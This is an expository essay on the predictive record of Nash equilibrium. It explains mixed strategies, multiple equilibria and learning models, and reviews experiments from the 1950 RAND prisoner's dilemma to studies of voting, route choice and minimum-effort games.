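# Game theory's predictive record: where Nash equilibrium fits observed play, and whether its refinements rescue the theory

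## What a Nash equilibrium predicts and why anyone should expect it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose, such as poker, chess, auctions, elections, wage bargaining and arms races. Its main prediction is that people will play a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash worked out the idea as a graduate student at Princeton in 1949, and in 1994 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who had extended it. A rule that predicts the outcomes of a game is called a solution concept. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), from that year's Nobel seminar, quotes a survey that found economists by then applied Nash equilibrium more often than any other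 solution concept.

Researchers have argued about how well Nash equilibrium predicts play since two mathematicians ran the first experiment on it in January 1950. They disagree about the data and about what theorists did when the data went against them. A theorist can respond to a failed prediction by changing the equilibrium concept or the description of the game, and a theory that anyone can repair in these ways after every failure is hard to test.

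### A game and its equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs that result from every combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan covering every point at which the player might have to choose. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is a single action. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much a player values each outcome, and they need not stand for money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Game Theory* mentions that players may care about winning or feeling guilty. Experimenters usually pay cash and treat it as the payoff, which is convenient, but participants may also care about other things.

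In the game below, each cell shows Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do or what the player expects them to do. If Row expects Left, Top gives Row 9 and Bottom gives 0, so Top is the best response. But if Column expects Top, Column's best response is Right. Row's best response to Right is Bottom, Column's best response to Bottom is Left, and Row's best response to Left is Top again. In every cell, one of the players would do better by switching, so no pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium.

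The equilibrium of this game is in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions at random, with a set probability for each, as when a tax inspector audits each return with a probability of one in twenty. Nash proved in his thesis that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

In this game's equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability *p* and Column plays Left with probability *q*. On average, Top earns Row 9*q* and Bottom earns Row 1 − *q*. Row is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, since otherwise Row would always play the more profitable action. Setting 9*q* = 1 − *q* gives *q* = 1/10. Column earns 1 − *p* on average from Left and *p* from Right, and these are equal when *p* = 1/2. So Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in ten. Row averages 0.9 per round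 and Column 0.5.

Each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the *other* player's payoffs. Replace the 9 with any prize *x*. Row's condition becomes *xq* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/(1 + *x*), while *x* does not appear in Column's condition. With a prize of 1, both players choose each action half the time. When the prize rises to 9, Column should cut Left from 50% to 10%, but Row should still play Top half the time, even though the prize is Row's. If Row played Top 60% of the time, Column would do best to play Right always, and Top would then earn Row nothing. Common sense would instead predict that Row plays Top more often when the prize rises. Experimenters have used several games with this asymmetric structure, in which the two predictions differ, among them McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*.

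### When a game has several equilibria

The game above has exactly one equilibrium, but many games have more. The usual example is the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters who all cooperate catch a stag, but any one of them can abandon the others and settle for a rabbit. Mailath's *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (1998) recasts the game as a team of workers whose output depends on the lowest effort anyone puts in. A worker who puts in high effort gets 5 if everyone else does too, and 0 if anyone else slacks. A worker who puts in low effort gets 3 regardless of what the others do.

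If Bruce, a member of the team, expects the others to work hard, his best response is to work hard too. If he expects any of them to slack, his best response is to slack. When he is unsure, he should work hard as long as he puts the chance of a slacker at no more than 0.4. Everyone working hard is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone slacking, although they would all be better off if everyone worked hard. A team of two also has a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each works hard with probability 0.6.

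This makes the theory hard to test. Whatever Bruce does, his action belongs to some equilibrium, so his behaviour alone can never contradict the prediction. Only a mismatch between the team members' actions can. The definition also gives no reason to predict hard work over slacking. Theorists have looked for such reasons in refinements, extra conditions that keep some equilibria of a game and discard the rest. But the best-known refinements keep both equilibria here, because in each one every worker strictly prefers to do what the others are doing.

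### Two reasons to expect equilibrium

Nash gave two reasons for expecting people to reach an equilibrium, both in the last pages of his thesis. Kuhn and colleagues noted that neither appears in any of his other publications.

One argument for expecting equilibrium play is deductive. On page 23 Nash asked what a "rational" prediction of rational players' behaviour would be. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, imagine an adviser who tells every player what to do. If the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring it while the others follow it. Perfectly rational players who can each work out the correct advice for themselves should therefore arrive at an equilibrium. Holt and Roth add that if everyone announced their equilibrium strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. But the argument shows only that if there is a single correct prediction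 and everybody knows it, that prediction must be a Nash equilibrium. Mailath objects that the existence of such a prediction is what is in dispute.

Nash's other reason, which he called the "mass action" interpretation and set out on page 21, requires much less of the players. Many people play each role of the game repeatedly and drift towards choices that have worked well. They need not understand the whole game or reason about one another. An equilibrium is a point where the drifting stops, or, as the economist David Levine puts it in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a setting in which "no further learning is possible". The 9-1 game can then be in equilibrium without anyone choosing at random, if half of the people in Row's role always play Top and one in ten of the people in Column's role always play Left.

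If players reach equilibrium by deduction, clever players should play it the first time they see a game. If they learn it through experience, the theory makes no prediction about first encounters, so beginners' failure to play it in a laboratory is not evidence against the theory. Mailath reviewed the alternatives and judged learning to be the best available justification for expecting equilibrium.

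### Why rational players can still hold wrong beliefs

Nash equilibrium assumes that players are rational, in that each chooses a best response to their beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs are correct. Mailath uses two workers, Bruce and Sheila, to show that the first assumption doesn't guarantee the second. Bruce works hard because he thinks everyone else will, while Sheila slacks because she thinks everyone else will slack. Neither has made an error of reasoning, but the result is not an equilibrium because both are wrong about their colleagues.

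Even if the players know each other to be rational, and know that they know it, they need not play an equilibrium. This knowledge rules out only strategies that could not be a best response to a reasonable belief about equally rational opponents. Game theorists call the remaining strategies "rationalizable". In both the stag hunt and the 9-1 game, every strategy is rationalizable. In the 9-1 game, for example, Row can play Top if Row expects Left. Row can expect Left by thinking that Column expects Bottom, and Column can expect Bottom by thinking that Row expects Right. Row can expect Right by thinking that Column expects Top, and the same reasoning then repeats. Every cell of the table is therefore consistent with two rational players who are sure of each other's rationality.

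Something else has to align the players' beliefs. Talking beforehand can do this, since an agreement that everyone expects everyone to keep must be an equilibrium. But it does not always work. Mailath reports an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann in which low effort yields 4 instead of 3 when all the others work hard. Bruce now gains from his colleagues' hard work whatever he intends to do, so he will promise high effort either way, and his colleagues learn nothing from his promise. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that some feature of the setting or of the players' shared past can make one way of playing obvious to all, as an equal split often is in bargaining. Such focal points depend on the players' background, and the Internet Encyclopedia's article describes little systematic work on what makes a strategy focal. Aumann and Adam Brandenburger derived equilibrium more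 formally in 1995 from the assumption that every player knows what the others conjecture, but Mailath did not think this much of an improvement on assuming equilibrium outright.

Recent theory has weakened these assumptions without removing the gap. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) covers almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It derives the set of actions used in equilibrium from each player's own rationality and a shared understanding that plausible actions stay plausible when implausible ones are removed. The argument does not determine the probabilities of those actions, or which equilibrium people settle on in coordination games. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2026) proves that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept satisfying four simple axioms. However,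 *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) points out that an earlier set of axioms that also singled out Nash equilibrium no longer does so once players' random choices may be correlated.

### What counts as a fit

Researchers can mean different things when they report that behaviour "fits" equilibrium. They may test whether people made the exact choice predicted. This works when the equilibrium consists of fixed actions, but in the 9-1 game Row should play both Top and Bottom some of the time, so researchers have to compare the prediction with frequencies over many rounds or many players. Or they may change a payoff and test whether behaviour moves in the same direction as the equilibrium. This is often an easier standard to meet. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, report that laboratory subjects typically respond to changes in incentives,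 although their average behaviour can be far from the predicted point.

Two experiments show how much the choice of standard matters. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had University of Virginia students play a game with the same structure as the 9-1 game once, for cash. In the symmetric version, Row earned 80 cents at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise, while Column earned 40 cents where Row earned 80 and 80 cents where Row earned 40. In equilibrium, each player chooses each action with 50% probability, and the students' choices were as close to an even split as an odd number of players in each role allowed. Goeree and Holt then raised Row's payoff at Top-Left to $3.20.

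| | Equilibrium, symmetric | Observed, symmetric | Equilibrium, raised prize | Observed, raised prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 50% | 48% | 50% | 96% |
| **Column plays Left** | 50% | 48% | 12.5% | 16% |

Nash equilibrium correctly predicts the direction in which the Column players' choices changed and comes close on how often they chose each action. It is wrong on both counts for the Row players, whose choices should not have changed at all but changed a great deal. Given how the Row players actually behaved, the Column players were right to favor Right and would have earned more on average by playing it every time. Someone who reported only half of this table could make Nash equilibrium look like either a clear success or a clear failure. The asymmetric result also makes the near-perfect fit in the symmetric version less impressive, since people with no idea of equilibrium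 might split evenly between two actions that look alike.

### The first test: RAND, January 1950

The experiment that opened the argument used a game in which none of the difficulties about beliefs arises. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that the US Air Force funded. According to Goeree and Holt, they doubted that people would behave as Nash's theory required and designed a test on the very day they heard about his proof. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* gives the payoffs, with Player 1's first:

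| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a rational player defects without needing any belief about the opponent. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would earn more if both cooperated. Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, later saw the game's payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story about two prisoners that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name.

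Dresher and Flood had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they wanted to know whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. The two players did not settle into it, and Goeree and Holt describe "a fair amount of cooperation". In a second-hand account on the economics site Econlib (2013), one player was the economist Armen Alchian, and his partner, a mathematician, tried cooperating first. Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and their cooperation broke down just before the end. Two players are a tiny sample, but Holt and Roth write that innumerable later experiments also found that players cooperated at least some of the time.

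Nash objected in a note that Flood and Dresher printed as a footnote. He wrote that the hundred rounds were "one large multi-move game", with too much interaction between rounds to count as separate trials. He was right about the design, since a player who defects in one round may be punished in the next. But the equilibrium prediction for the large game is still defection in all hundred rounds, provided both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so cooperating in the round before cannot secure any later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Nash kept the equilibrium concept and changed only the description of the game. Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958) reported six experiments and suggested ways theorists might modify the theory itself.

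Holt and Roth defend the concept more modestly. They argue that even where it fails to predict people's actual choices, it shows that cooperation is unstable and so explains why people find it hard to maintain. The late collapse of cooperation in Alchian's game is consistent with this. But the claim is much weaker than a prediction of defection, and only steady or nearly steady cooperation from the first round to the last would count against it.

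Nash's complaint left experimenters with a practical problem. People who play a game only once have no motive to build a reputation with the other player, but they also have no chance to learn, and Goeree and Holt acknowledge that some of the behavior observed may reflect confusion. Playing repeatedly against the same partner restores the motive to build a reputation. Experimenters therefore have to shuffle the pairs after every round to give players experience without that motive.

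## The case that experienced players reach equilibrium

The main defence of Nash equilibrium is limited to experienced players. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and George Mailath, economists who have worked on learning in games, expect people to play an equilibrium only after they have played a game often enough to learn what others do and which of their own choices work well. Mailath describes equilibrium as the steady state of a community whose members move towards better payoffs by trial and error, without looking far ahead. The players in his models copy whatever has worked. They ignore how their own behaviour will affect what others do later, and they don't realise that the others are adjusting too.

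Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, give three reasons to think that people reach equilibrium by learning from experience rather than by reasoning. Commuters at rush hour could not work out the best route by reasoning about every other driver, so if they find good routes, they must do it by trial and error. First attempts in laboratory games usually look nothing like equilibrium, but in many games play moves towards it as people repeat the game and see the results. When a game has several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, it is hard to see how reasoning alone could lead people to the same one.

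Defenders of this view can explain away any failure by saying that the players needed more practice. They therefore need an account of how people learn, and of when learning should and should not end in equilibrium.

### Fictitious play

The oldest such account is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the opponent's next action, and chooses a best response to them.

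In the two-person version of the team game, a worker's best response is to work hard if they think the chance of the other working hard is above 60%. For their starting beliefs, suppose Bruce begins as if he had already seen Sheila work hard four times and slack once, and Sheila begins as if she had seen Bruce work hard once and slack three times.

| Round | Bruce's estimate that Sheila works hard | Bruce's choice | Sheila's estimate that Bruce works hard | Sheila's choice |
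|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 = 80% | High | 1/4 = 25% | Low |
| 2 | 4/6 = 67% | High | 2/5 = 40% | Low |
| 3 | 4/7 = 57% | Low | 3/6 = 50% | Low |
| 4 | 4/8 = 50% | Low | 3/7 = 43% | Low |
| 5 | 4/9 = 44% | Low | 3/8 = 38% | Low |

Seeing Bruce work hard was slowly raising Sheila's estimate that he would do so again, but he switched to slacking before she switched to working hard. From round 3 both slack, and neither ever changes again because every further round makes each of them surer that the other will slack. If Sheila had started with one imaginary observation of Bruce working hard and one of him slacking, she would have slacked in round 1, seen him work hard, raised her estimate to 67% and worked hard from round 2 onwards. Bruce's estimate after round 1 would still have been 67%, so both would have kept working hard permanently. Small differences in initial beliefs can therefore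 decide which equilibrium people reach.

If each player settles on one action, those actions must form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Bruce and Sheila have settled, but another action would give Bruce a strictly higher payoff against the one Sheila now always plays. As the rounds go by, her current action makes up a growing share of his tally, until the older observations hardly count. Eventually the other action must look better to him and he switches, which contradicts the assumption that he had settled. The same goes for Sheila. The argument does not depend on exactly how players form their beliefs, so long as they end up choosing best responses to the record of play. Fudenberg and David Kreps proved in 1993 that it extends to mixed strategies: if the long-run frequencies of both players' actions converge, they converge to a mixed equilibrium, even though neither player ever deliberately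 randomises.

This argument holds only if play settles down, and it may not. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle in a game with three actions per player, with each cycle longer than the last, so that even the frequencies of the actions never settle down.

Fictitious play is also a poor description of individuals. Someone who follows it is predictable, so a clever opponent can exploit them. It also implies that a tiny change in belief can flip a player from never choosing an action to always choosing it, whereas Fudenberg and Levine note that individual play stays noisy even in experiments that converge. Fudenberg and Kreps dealt with both problems by adding small random shocks to the payoffs. The resting point then becomes what is now called a quantal response equilibrium, where players make errors, but less often when an error would lose them more. In another family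 of models, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev brought from psychology into game theory in 1995, players hold no beliefs about other players and repeat actions that have earned them high payoffs.

### Wrong beliefs about what never happens

For settled play to be a Nash equilibrium, players must see enough to work out how their other options would have done. When everyone moves at once, seeing the opponent's action is enough. But when players move in turn, each sees only the reply to the move they made, and can stay wrong forever about the replies to other moves.

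Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a game between the US Federal Reserve and a representative consumer. The Fed chooses high or low inflation, and the consumer observes the choice and then "chooses" high or low unemployment. The Fed gets 2 if unemployment is low and another 1 if inflation is low. The consumer gets 1 for low unemployment and 0 for high unemployment, whatever the inflation rate.

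| The Fed's payoff | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Low inflation** | 3 | 1 |
| **High inflation** | 2 | 0 |

The consumer always prefers low unemployment, so the Fed could get a payoff of 3 by choosing low inflation. But suppose the Fed believes low inflation would cause high unemployment. It then expects 1 from low inflation and 2 from high inflation, so it chooses high inflation. It sees low unemployment, as it expected, and learns nothing about what low inflation would do. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Everyone plays a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs match everything they observe, but their beliefs about off-path behaviour (what players would do at points that play never reaches) may be false.

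Many American policymakers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that a little extra inflation would permanently lower unemployment, and Fudenberg and Levine estimate that the Fed took four decades to learn otherwise. They do not claim that the simple game explains the whole episode. Thomas Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha argued in 2006 that self-confirming equilibrium cannot account for the acceleration of inflation in the 1970s or its dramatic fall in the 1980s, and they built a more detailed model in which the Fed gradually learns from data it receives even while inflation is high. Players can also discover that their beliefs are wrong by experimenting, which appeals more to patient players and less to those who would lose a great deal if the experiment failed.

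Self-confirming equilibrium makes the defence more realistic, but it allows more outcomes than Nash equilibrium does. An experienced player can lose a third of the available payoff every round, as the Fed does here, and still be in a self-confirming equilibrium.

### How close is close enough

In 1980 Roy Radner proposed a different relaxation, approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount, usually written ε, by changing only their own strategy. In *You Can Fool Some of the People…*, a chapter of *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, Levine argues that economists should judge Nash equilibrium by this amount, that is, by how much more money players could have made, rather than by whether their behaviour "looks like" equilibrium.

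His test case is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If players care only about money, the second should accept any positive amount and the first should offer about five cents. Actual offers are often near $5, far above that prediction. Even so, Fudenberg and Levine calculated in 1997 that players lost an average of $0.99 per game by not choosing best responses to how others behaved. Most of the loss came from proposers who misjudged how likely the other player was to reject their offer, and a smaller part came from people who turned money down.

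A tolerance of $0.99 excludes very little, since it allows both the five-cent offers and the $5 offers. Levine accepts that the trouble with approximate equilibrium is that "it makes too many predictions", but replies that economists can work out beforehand how wide the range will be. In some games a small tolerance allows only outcomes close to the exact equilibrium, so observed play could contradict the theory. In the ultimatum game it allows almost any outcome, so a correct prediction is weak evidence for the theory. The most informative evidence on experienced players should therefore come from games in which even approximate equilibria are close together.

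### Prices in laboratory markets

Levine's chapter *Does Economic Theory Work?* describes an auction experiment that Roth and colleagues published in 1991. Nine buyers bid in steps of five cents for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller, and a lottery broke ties for the highest bid. If everyone bids $9.90, each buyer has a one-in-nine chance of gaining ten cents, but a buyer who raises their bid to $9.95 gains five cents for certain. Raising the bid is also profitable at every lower price, so in equilibrium the winning bid must be $9.95 or $10. Participants played ten auctions against changing rivals. By the seventh, the price was $9.95 or $10 in every case, and in most cases it had reached that level well before.

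The best-known market experiments are Vernon Smith's, published in 1962, which Fudenberg and Levine cite among the classic evidence of learning. Smith privately gave each buyer a maximum price and each seller a minimum, let them call out bids and offers, and then repeated the trading day with the same values. Prices generally moved towards the level at which supply equals demand. The experiments tested competitive equilibrium, in which traders take the price as given. In a Nash equilibrium, each trader also allows for their own small influence on the price. The two predictions are close when there are many traders, so Smith's results don't distinguish between them.

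Market experiments may not provide much evidence about learning. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss, and the programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. The rules of the market can therefore produce much of the efficiency that observers credit to the traders.

In an experiment by Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger, competitive equilibrium and Nash equilibrium predicted slightly different prices. Five suppliers chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The competitive price was 60, and the Nash price was 65 because each supplier should hold back some output to keep the price up. If suppliers expected the last price to continue and ignored their own influence on the market price, they would produce nothing after a low price and far too much after a high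 one, and the market would keep swinging between extremes. The participants instead brought the price to about 65 quite quickly. Fudenberg and Levine could reproduce both the convergence and its speed by assuming that suppliers expected the average of the last two prices.

### Entering markets and choosing roads

In a market entry game, each person decides whether to enter a market or stay out. Staying out pays a fixed amount, and entering pays less the more people enter. Suppose staying out pays $1, and entering pays $1 if twelve people enter, plus ten cents for each entrant fewer than twelve or minus ten cents for each entrant above twelve. Twelve entrants is then an equilibrium, because no entrant would gain by leaving and anyone else would lose ten cents by entering. Eleven is also an equilibrium, since a twelfth entrant would gain nothing. The theory predicts how many people enter but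 not which ones. Daniel Kahneman ran a game of this kind in the 1980s. The number of entrants came close to the prediction even though the players could not communicate, and he wrote that to a psychologist it looked like magic.

Choosing between two roads is much the same problem. In an unusually long experiment, reported in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 minutes plus 2 for every driver on it, and the side road took 12 minutes plus 3 for every driver on it. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, both trips take 30 minutes, and anyone who switched alone would take 32 or 33. Any such split is therefore an equilibrium, whichever students take the main road.

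Over twelve sessions, the average number on the side road was 5.98 when students learned only their own travel time and 6.06 when they also learned the time on the other road. These averages fit the equilibrium almost exactly, but the groups never settled down. The number on the side road typically varied by 1.5 to 2 drivers from round to round, right up to the end, and on average four to five of the 18 students changed roads each round. These deviations had a substantial effect on travel times. In a round with eight drivers on the side road, they needed 36 minutes while the others needed 26.

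Selten and colleagues checked whether the students might have been playing a mixed equilibrium, in which each takes the main road with a probability of about 68%. They rejected this because it predicts 72% more switching than they saw and too few drivers on the side road. In every session, the students who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Some changed roads after a bad trip, and a smaller group changed after a good one, apparently expecting that a quick trip would attract a crowd next time. Reactions like these can hold the average at 6 because drivers leave whichever road is slow, even if no single round is in equilibrium.

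Levine's evidence from real traffic is an anecdote. For years he tried side streets to avoid a slow boulevard in Beverly Hills and never got to work any faster. On one trip, he rejoined the boulevard after ten minutes of tricky driving and was behind the same truck as before. Traffic engineers also routinely assume that drivers are in equilibrium, but using a convenient assumption in forecasts doesn't test it.

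*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used data on 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. Among students who used the same means of transport every morning, about 94% also took the same route every time. This shows that few of them were still trying out routes, though habit alone could produce the same result. The researchers then compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time, by the same means of transport. The slower students took on average nearly 6 minutes longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes.

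The companion paper, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), calls typical behaviour "nearly optimal", but a fifth of the journey is a large gap for that description. Some of the gap must be luck, since nobody knows in advance which bus will get stuck. But in close to half of the groups that could be followed over several days, the same student was fastest every day, which suggests that at least some of the others could have copied a better route. The comparison also leaves out any quicker route that no student in the group had tried, so the true losses could be larger. These commuters were at best in an approximate equilibrium, in which switching routes could still save someone several minutes.

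### Voting when it costs something

The defenders' most ambitious test concerns voter turnout. If people vote only to change the result, a vote is worth casting only when it might make or break a tie. That is very unlikely in a large election, so hardly anyone should vote. But if hardly anyone votes, a single vote is likely to matter again. In equilibrium, each voter has a cut-off and votes only when voting costs less than that. The cut-offs must be consistent with how close the resulting elections are, and calculating them takes a computer.

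In *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, Levine and Palfrey (2007) created this situation in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. They divided students into two parties of unequal size and paid 37 cents to each member of the winning party, splitting the prize in a tie. Each voter drew a private cost of voting, between nothing and roughly half the prize. Participants took part in fifty elections because nobody expected them to work out the equilibrium by reasoning alone. *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery* (Merlo and Palfrey, 2013) tabulates turnout in the elections with nine or more voters.

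| Smaller party v. larger party | Turnout, smaller party | Turnout, larger party | Overall turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v. 6 | 44% | 40% | 41% |
| 4 v. 5 | 48% | 45% | 47% |
| 9 v. 18 | 38% | 28% | 31% |
| 13 v. 14 | 39% | 36% | 37% |
| 17 v. 34 | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| 25 v. 26 | 39% | 36% | 38% |

Levine and Palfrey found all three of the differences in turnout that the equilibrium predicts. Turnout was lower in larger electorates, higher when the parties were nearly equal in size, and higher in the smaller party than in the larger one. Electorate size has the weakest effect in the table, as turnout in the closely matched elections did not fall between 27 and 51 voters.

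Equilibrium predicts the election results well but individual voters' decisions poorly. Levine's chapter compares the predicted and observed frequencies of close results and of upset wins by the smaller party. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and he concludes that it works "more or less perfectly". The research paper, however, reports that fewer people voted than equilibrium predicts in small electorates and more in large ones. Individual voters departed further from equilibrium. They often voted when the cost exceeded their expected gain, and often abstained when it did not. In this game such errors tend to cancel out, because when some people vote too often, the others have less reason to vote. Even for whole elections, the size of the error is not settled. When other experimenters repeated the nine-voter game and had voters commit to a cut-off before each election, they found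 turnout above the equilibrium level instead of below it.

Merlo and Palfrey tested the theory further by treating the maximum cost of voting as if it were unknown and estimating it from turnout alone, under four theories of why people vote. All four fit the turnout figures equally well once the researchers had allowed for random errors and fitted the unknown cost. The true maximum was 0.55 of the prize. The theory that people vote only to change the result gave an estimate of 0.57, while a theory in which voters follow whatever rule would be best for their party gave 5.9, more than ten times the true value. The accurate estimate is better evidence for the self-interested theory than a close fit to turnout, because Merlo and Palfrey had kept the true maximum out of the calculation.

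### Groups that settle on a bad equilibrium

In the minimum-effort game, which is the team game with more effort levels, learning often does lead to an equilibrium, but one that nobody wants. Each member's pay is the lowest effort in the group minus *c* times their own effort, with *c* between 0 and 1. If everyone chooses 4, a member would lose *c* by going up to 5 and 1 − *c* by dropping to 3. So it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose 4, or any other common level.

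John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the first experiments on this game in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose efforts from 1 to 7. Each student earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned $0.10. Within ten rounds the lowest effort in every group had fallen to 1. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, almost everyone moved to 7, although any common effort was still an equilibrium. Most people who played in fixed pairs also reached 7.

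The cost of effort matters so much because players are unsure what others will do. Raising one's effort by one step increases expected earnings only if the chance that everyone else will go at least that high exceeds the cost, *c*. A player must therefore be more than 25% sure of this when *c* is 0.25, and more than 75% sure when *c* is 0.75. Group size matters for the same reason. If *c* is 0.5, a single partner must be more than 50% likely to go that high, while fourteen others who choose independently must each be more than about 95% likely to do so. Play responds to both cost and group size, but neither changes the set of equilibria, so a theory that only lists the equilibria cannot explain the response. Goeree and Holt studied two-person and three-person groups, in some games where pay depended on the minimum effort and others where it depended on the median, and again found that people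 put in less effort when effort cost more.

Fudenberg and Levine report the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma when it has no known last round. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one half, but so can always defecting. The size of the loss from being the only cooperator doesn't affect whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, but it has a considerable effect on how people play in the laboratory. A rule that takes this loss into account, and requires a chance of at least two thirds in this example, fits the results of the 11 studies that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette reviewed fairly well. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that about 10 to 20% of participants always defected, even in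 conditions that strongly favour cooperation. In a related experiment, Fudenberg and two colleagues found that such players earned substantially less than those who returned cooperation for cooperation, and had not learned this despite their experience.

None of this contradicts the claim that experienced players reach *an* equilibrium, since a group stuck at effort 1 is playing one exactly. But the claim is of limited use for prediction because it leaves open which equilibrium they will reach. Longer play may also change the outcome. Selten and colleagues cite experiments by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart in which groups played minimum-effort games for 100 rounds and converged to the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

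### Play that keeps moving

In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, play may never settle. If a population leans towards rock, paper becomes the best choice, then scissors, then rock again. The only equilibrium has equal shares of each, and the population can cycle around it indefinitely.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, studied a market in which some customers see only one shop's price while others compare. A shop gains by undercutting its rivals until prices get so low that it earns more by charging the uninformed customers a high price. The only Nash equilibrium is a spread of prices. Learning theories, in which players adjust gradually, predict that play will settle on this spread for some parameters and move away from it for others. The experimenters tried one set of each kind. The theories correctly predicted where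 Nash equilibrium would do badly, as prices came close to the equilibrium spread in the first case and were generally too high in the second.

More recent work finds a predictable pattern in how play moves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, reanalysed six treatments from two experiments, one of them Cason and colleagues', in which people chose from a continuous range of prices or locations. They divided the range into intervals and used a standard model, in which successful strategies spread, to calculate how play should rotate near the Nash equilibrium. The predicted rotations were clearly present in all six treatments. The strongest pattern was the one with the longest wavelength, a single wave that travels round the whole range, as the model implied. They repeated the analysis with ten different numbers of intervals and got a significant result every time, but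 these results are not independent because they all come from the same six data sets.

Wang and colleagues take this as support for Nash equilibrium, which they call "the soul of the game system". They are partly right, because no one could calculate the cycles without first locating the equilibrium. But a shopkeeper or regulator predicting next week's price would be wrong to expect the equilibrium price, no matter how long the shops had been competing.

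### What experience has to include

Repetition does little unless players can make sense of what they see. Fudenberg and Alexander Peysakhovich had people bid for an object sold by a computer. The object's value to the computer was equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, and its value to the bidder was 3 higher. The computer sold whenever the bid exceeded the object's value to the computer. A higher bid wins more often, but a bid of *b* wins only objects whose value to the seller averages *b*/2. The expected profit is therefore (*b*/10)(3 − *b*/2), which is greatest at the equilibrium bid of 3. The average bid settled at 5.18, which earns less than half as much. Even after some 20 rounds, participants seemed to be reacting mainly to their last two results, which were largely luck. When the experimenters showed participants the average of ten results instead of each result separately,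 bids converged to the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that central banks and investment banks, which analyse long runs of data, may be more like the participants who saw averages.

Players also need opponents whose behaviour stays stable long enough to learn, and those opponents are usually learning too. When circumstances change suddenly, a long memory becomes a handicap. Fudenberg and Levine's example is aircraft hijacking. For decades crews and passengers cooperated with hijackers, and most hijackings ended peacefully. In their model, fighting back is worth −2 to the passengers, while giving in is worth −1 if the hijackers mean to release them and −3 if they do not. If three hijackers in four are murderous, giving in is worth −2.5 on average, so passengers should fight. On September 11, 2001, the passengers and crew of United Airlines Flight 93 attacked their hijackers 29 minutes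 after the hijacking began, having heard by telephone about the other planes. Fudenberg and Levine chose the payoffs afterwards, so the example does not test the theory. They use it partly to show a limit of their own approach, since no simple model of learning from one's own past results would have switched so fast. People also talk to each other and draw inferences about causes, which the models leave out.

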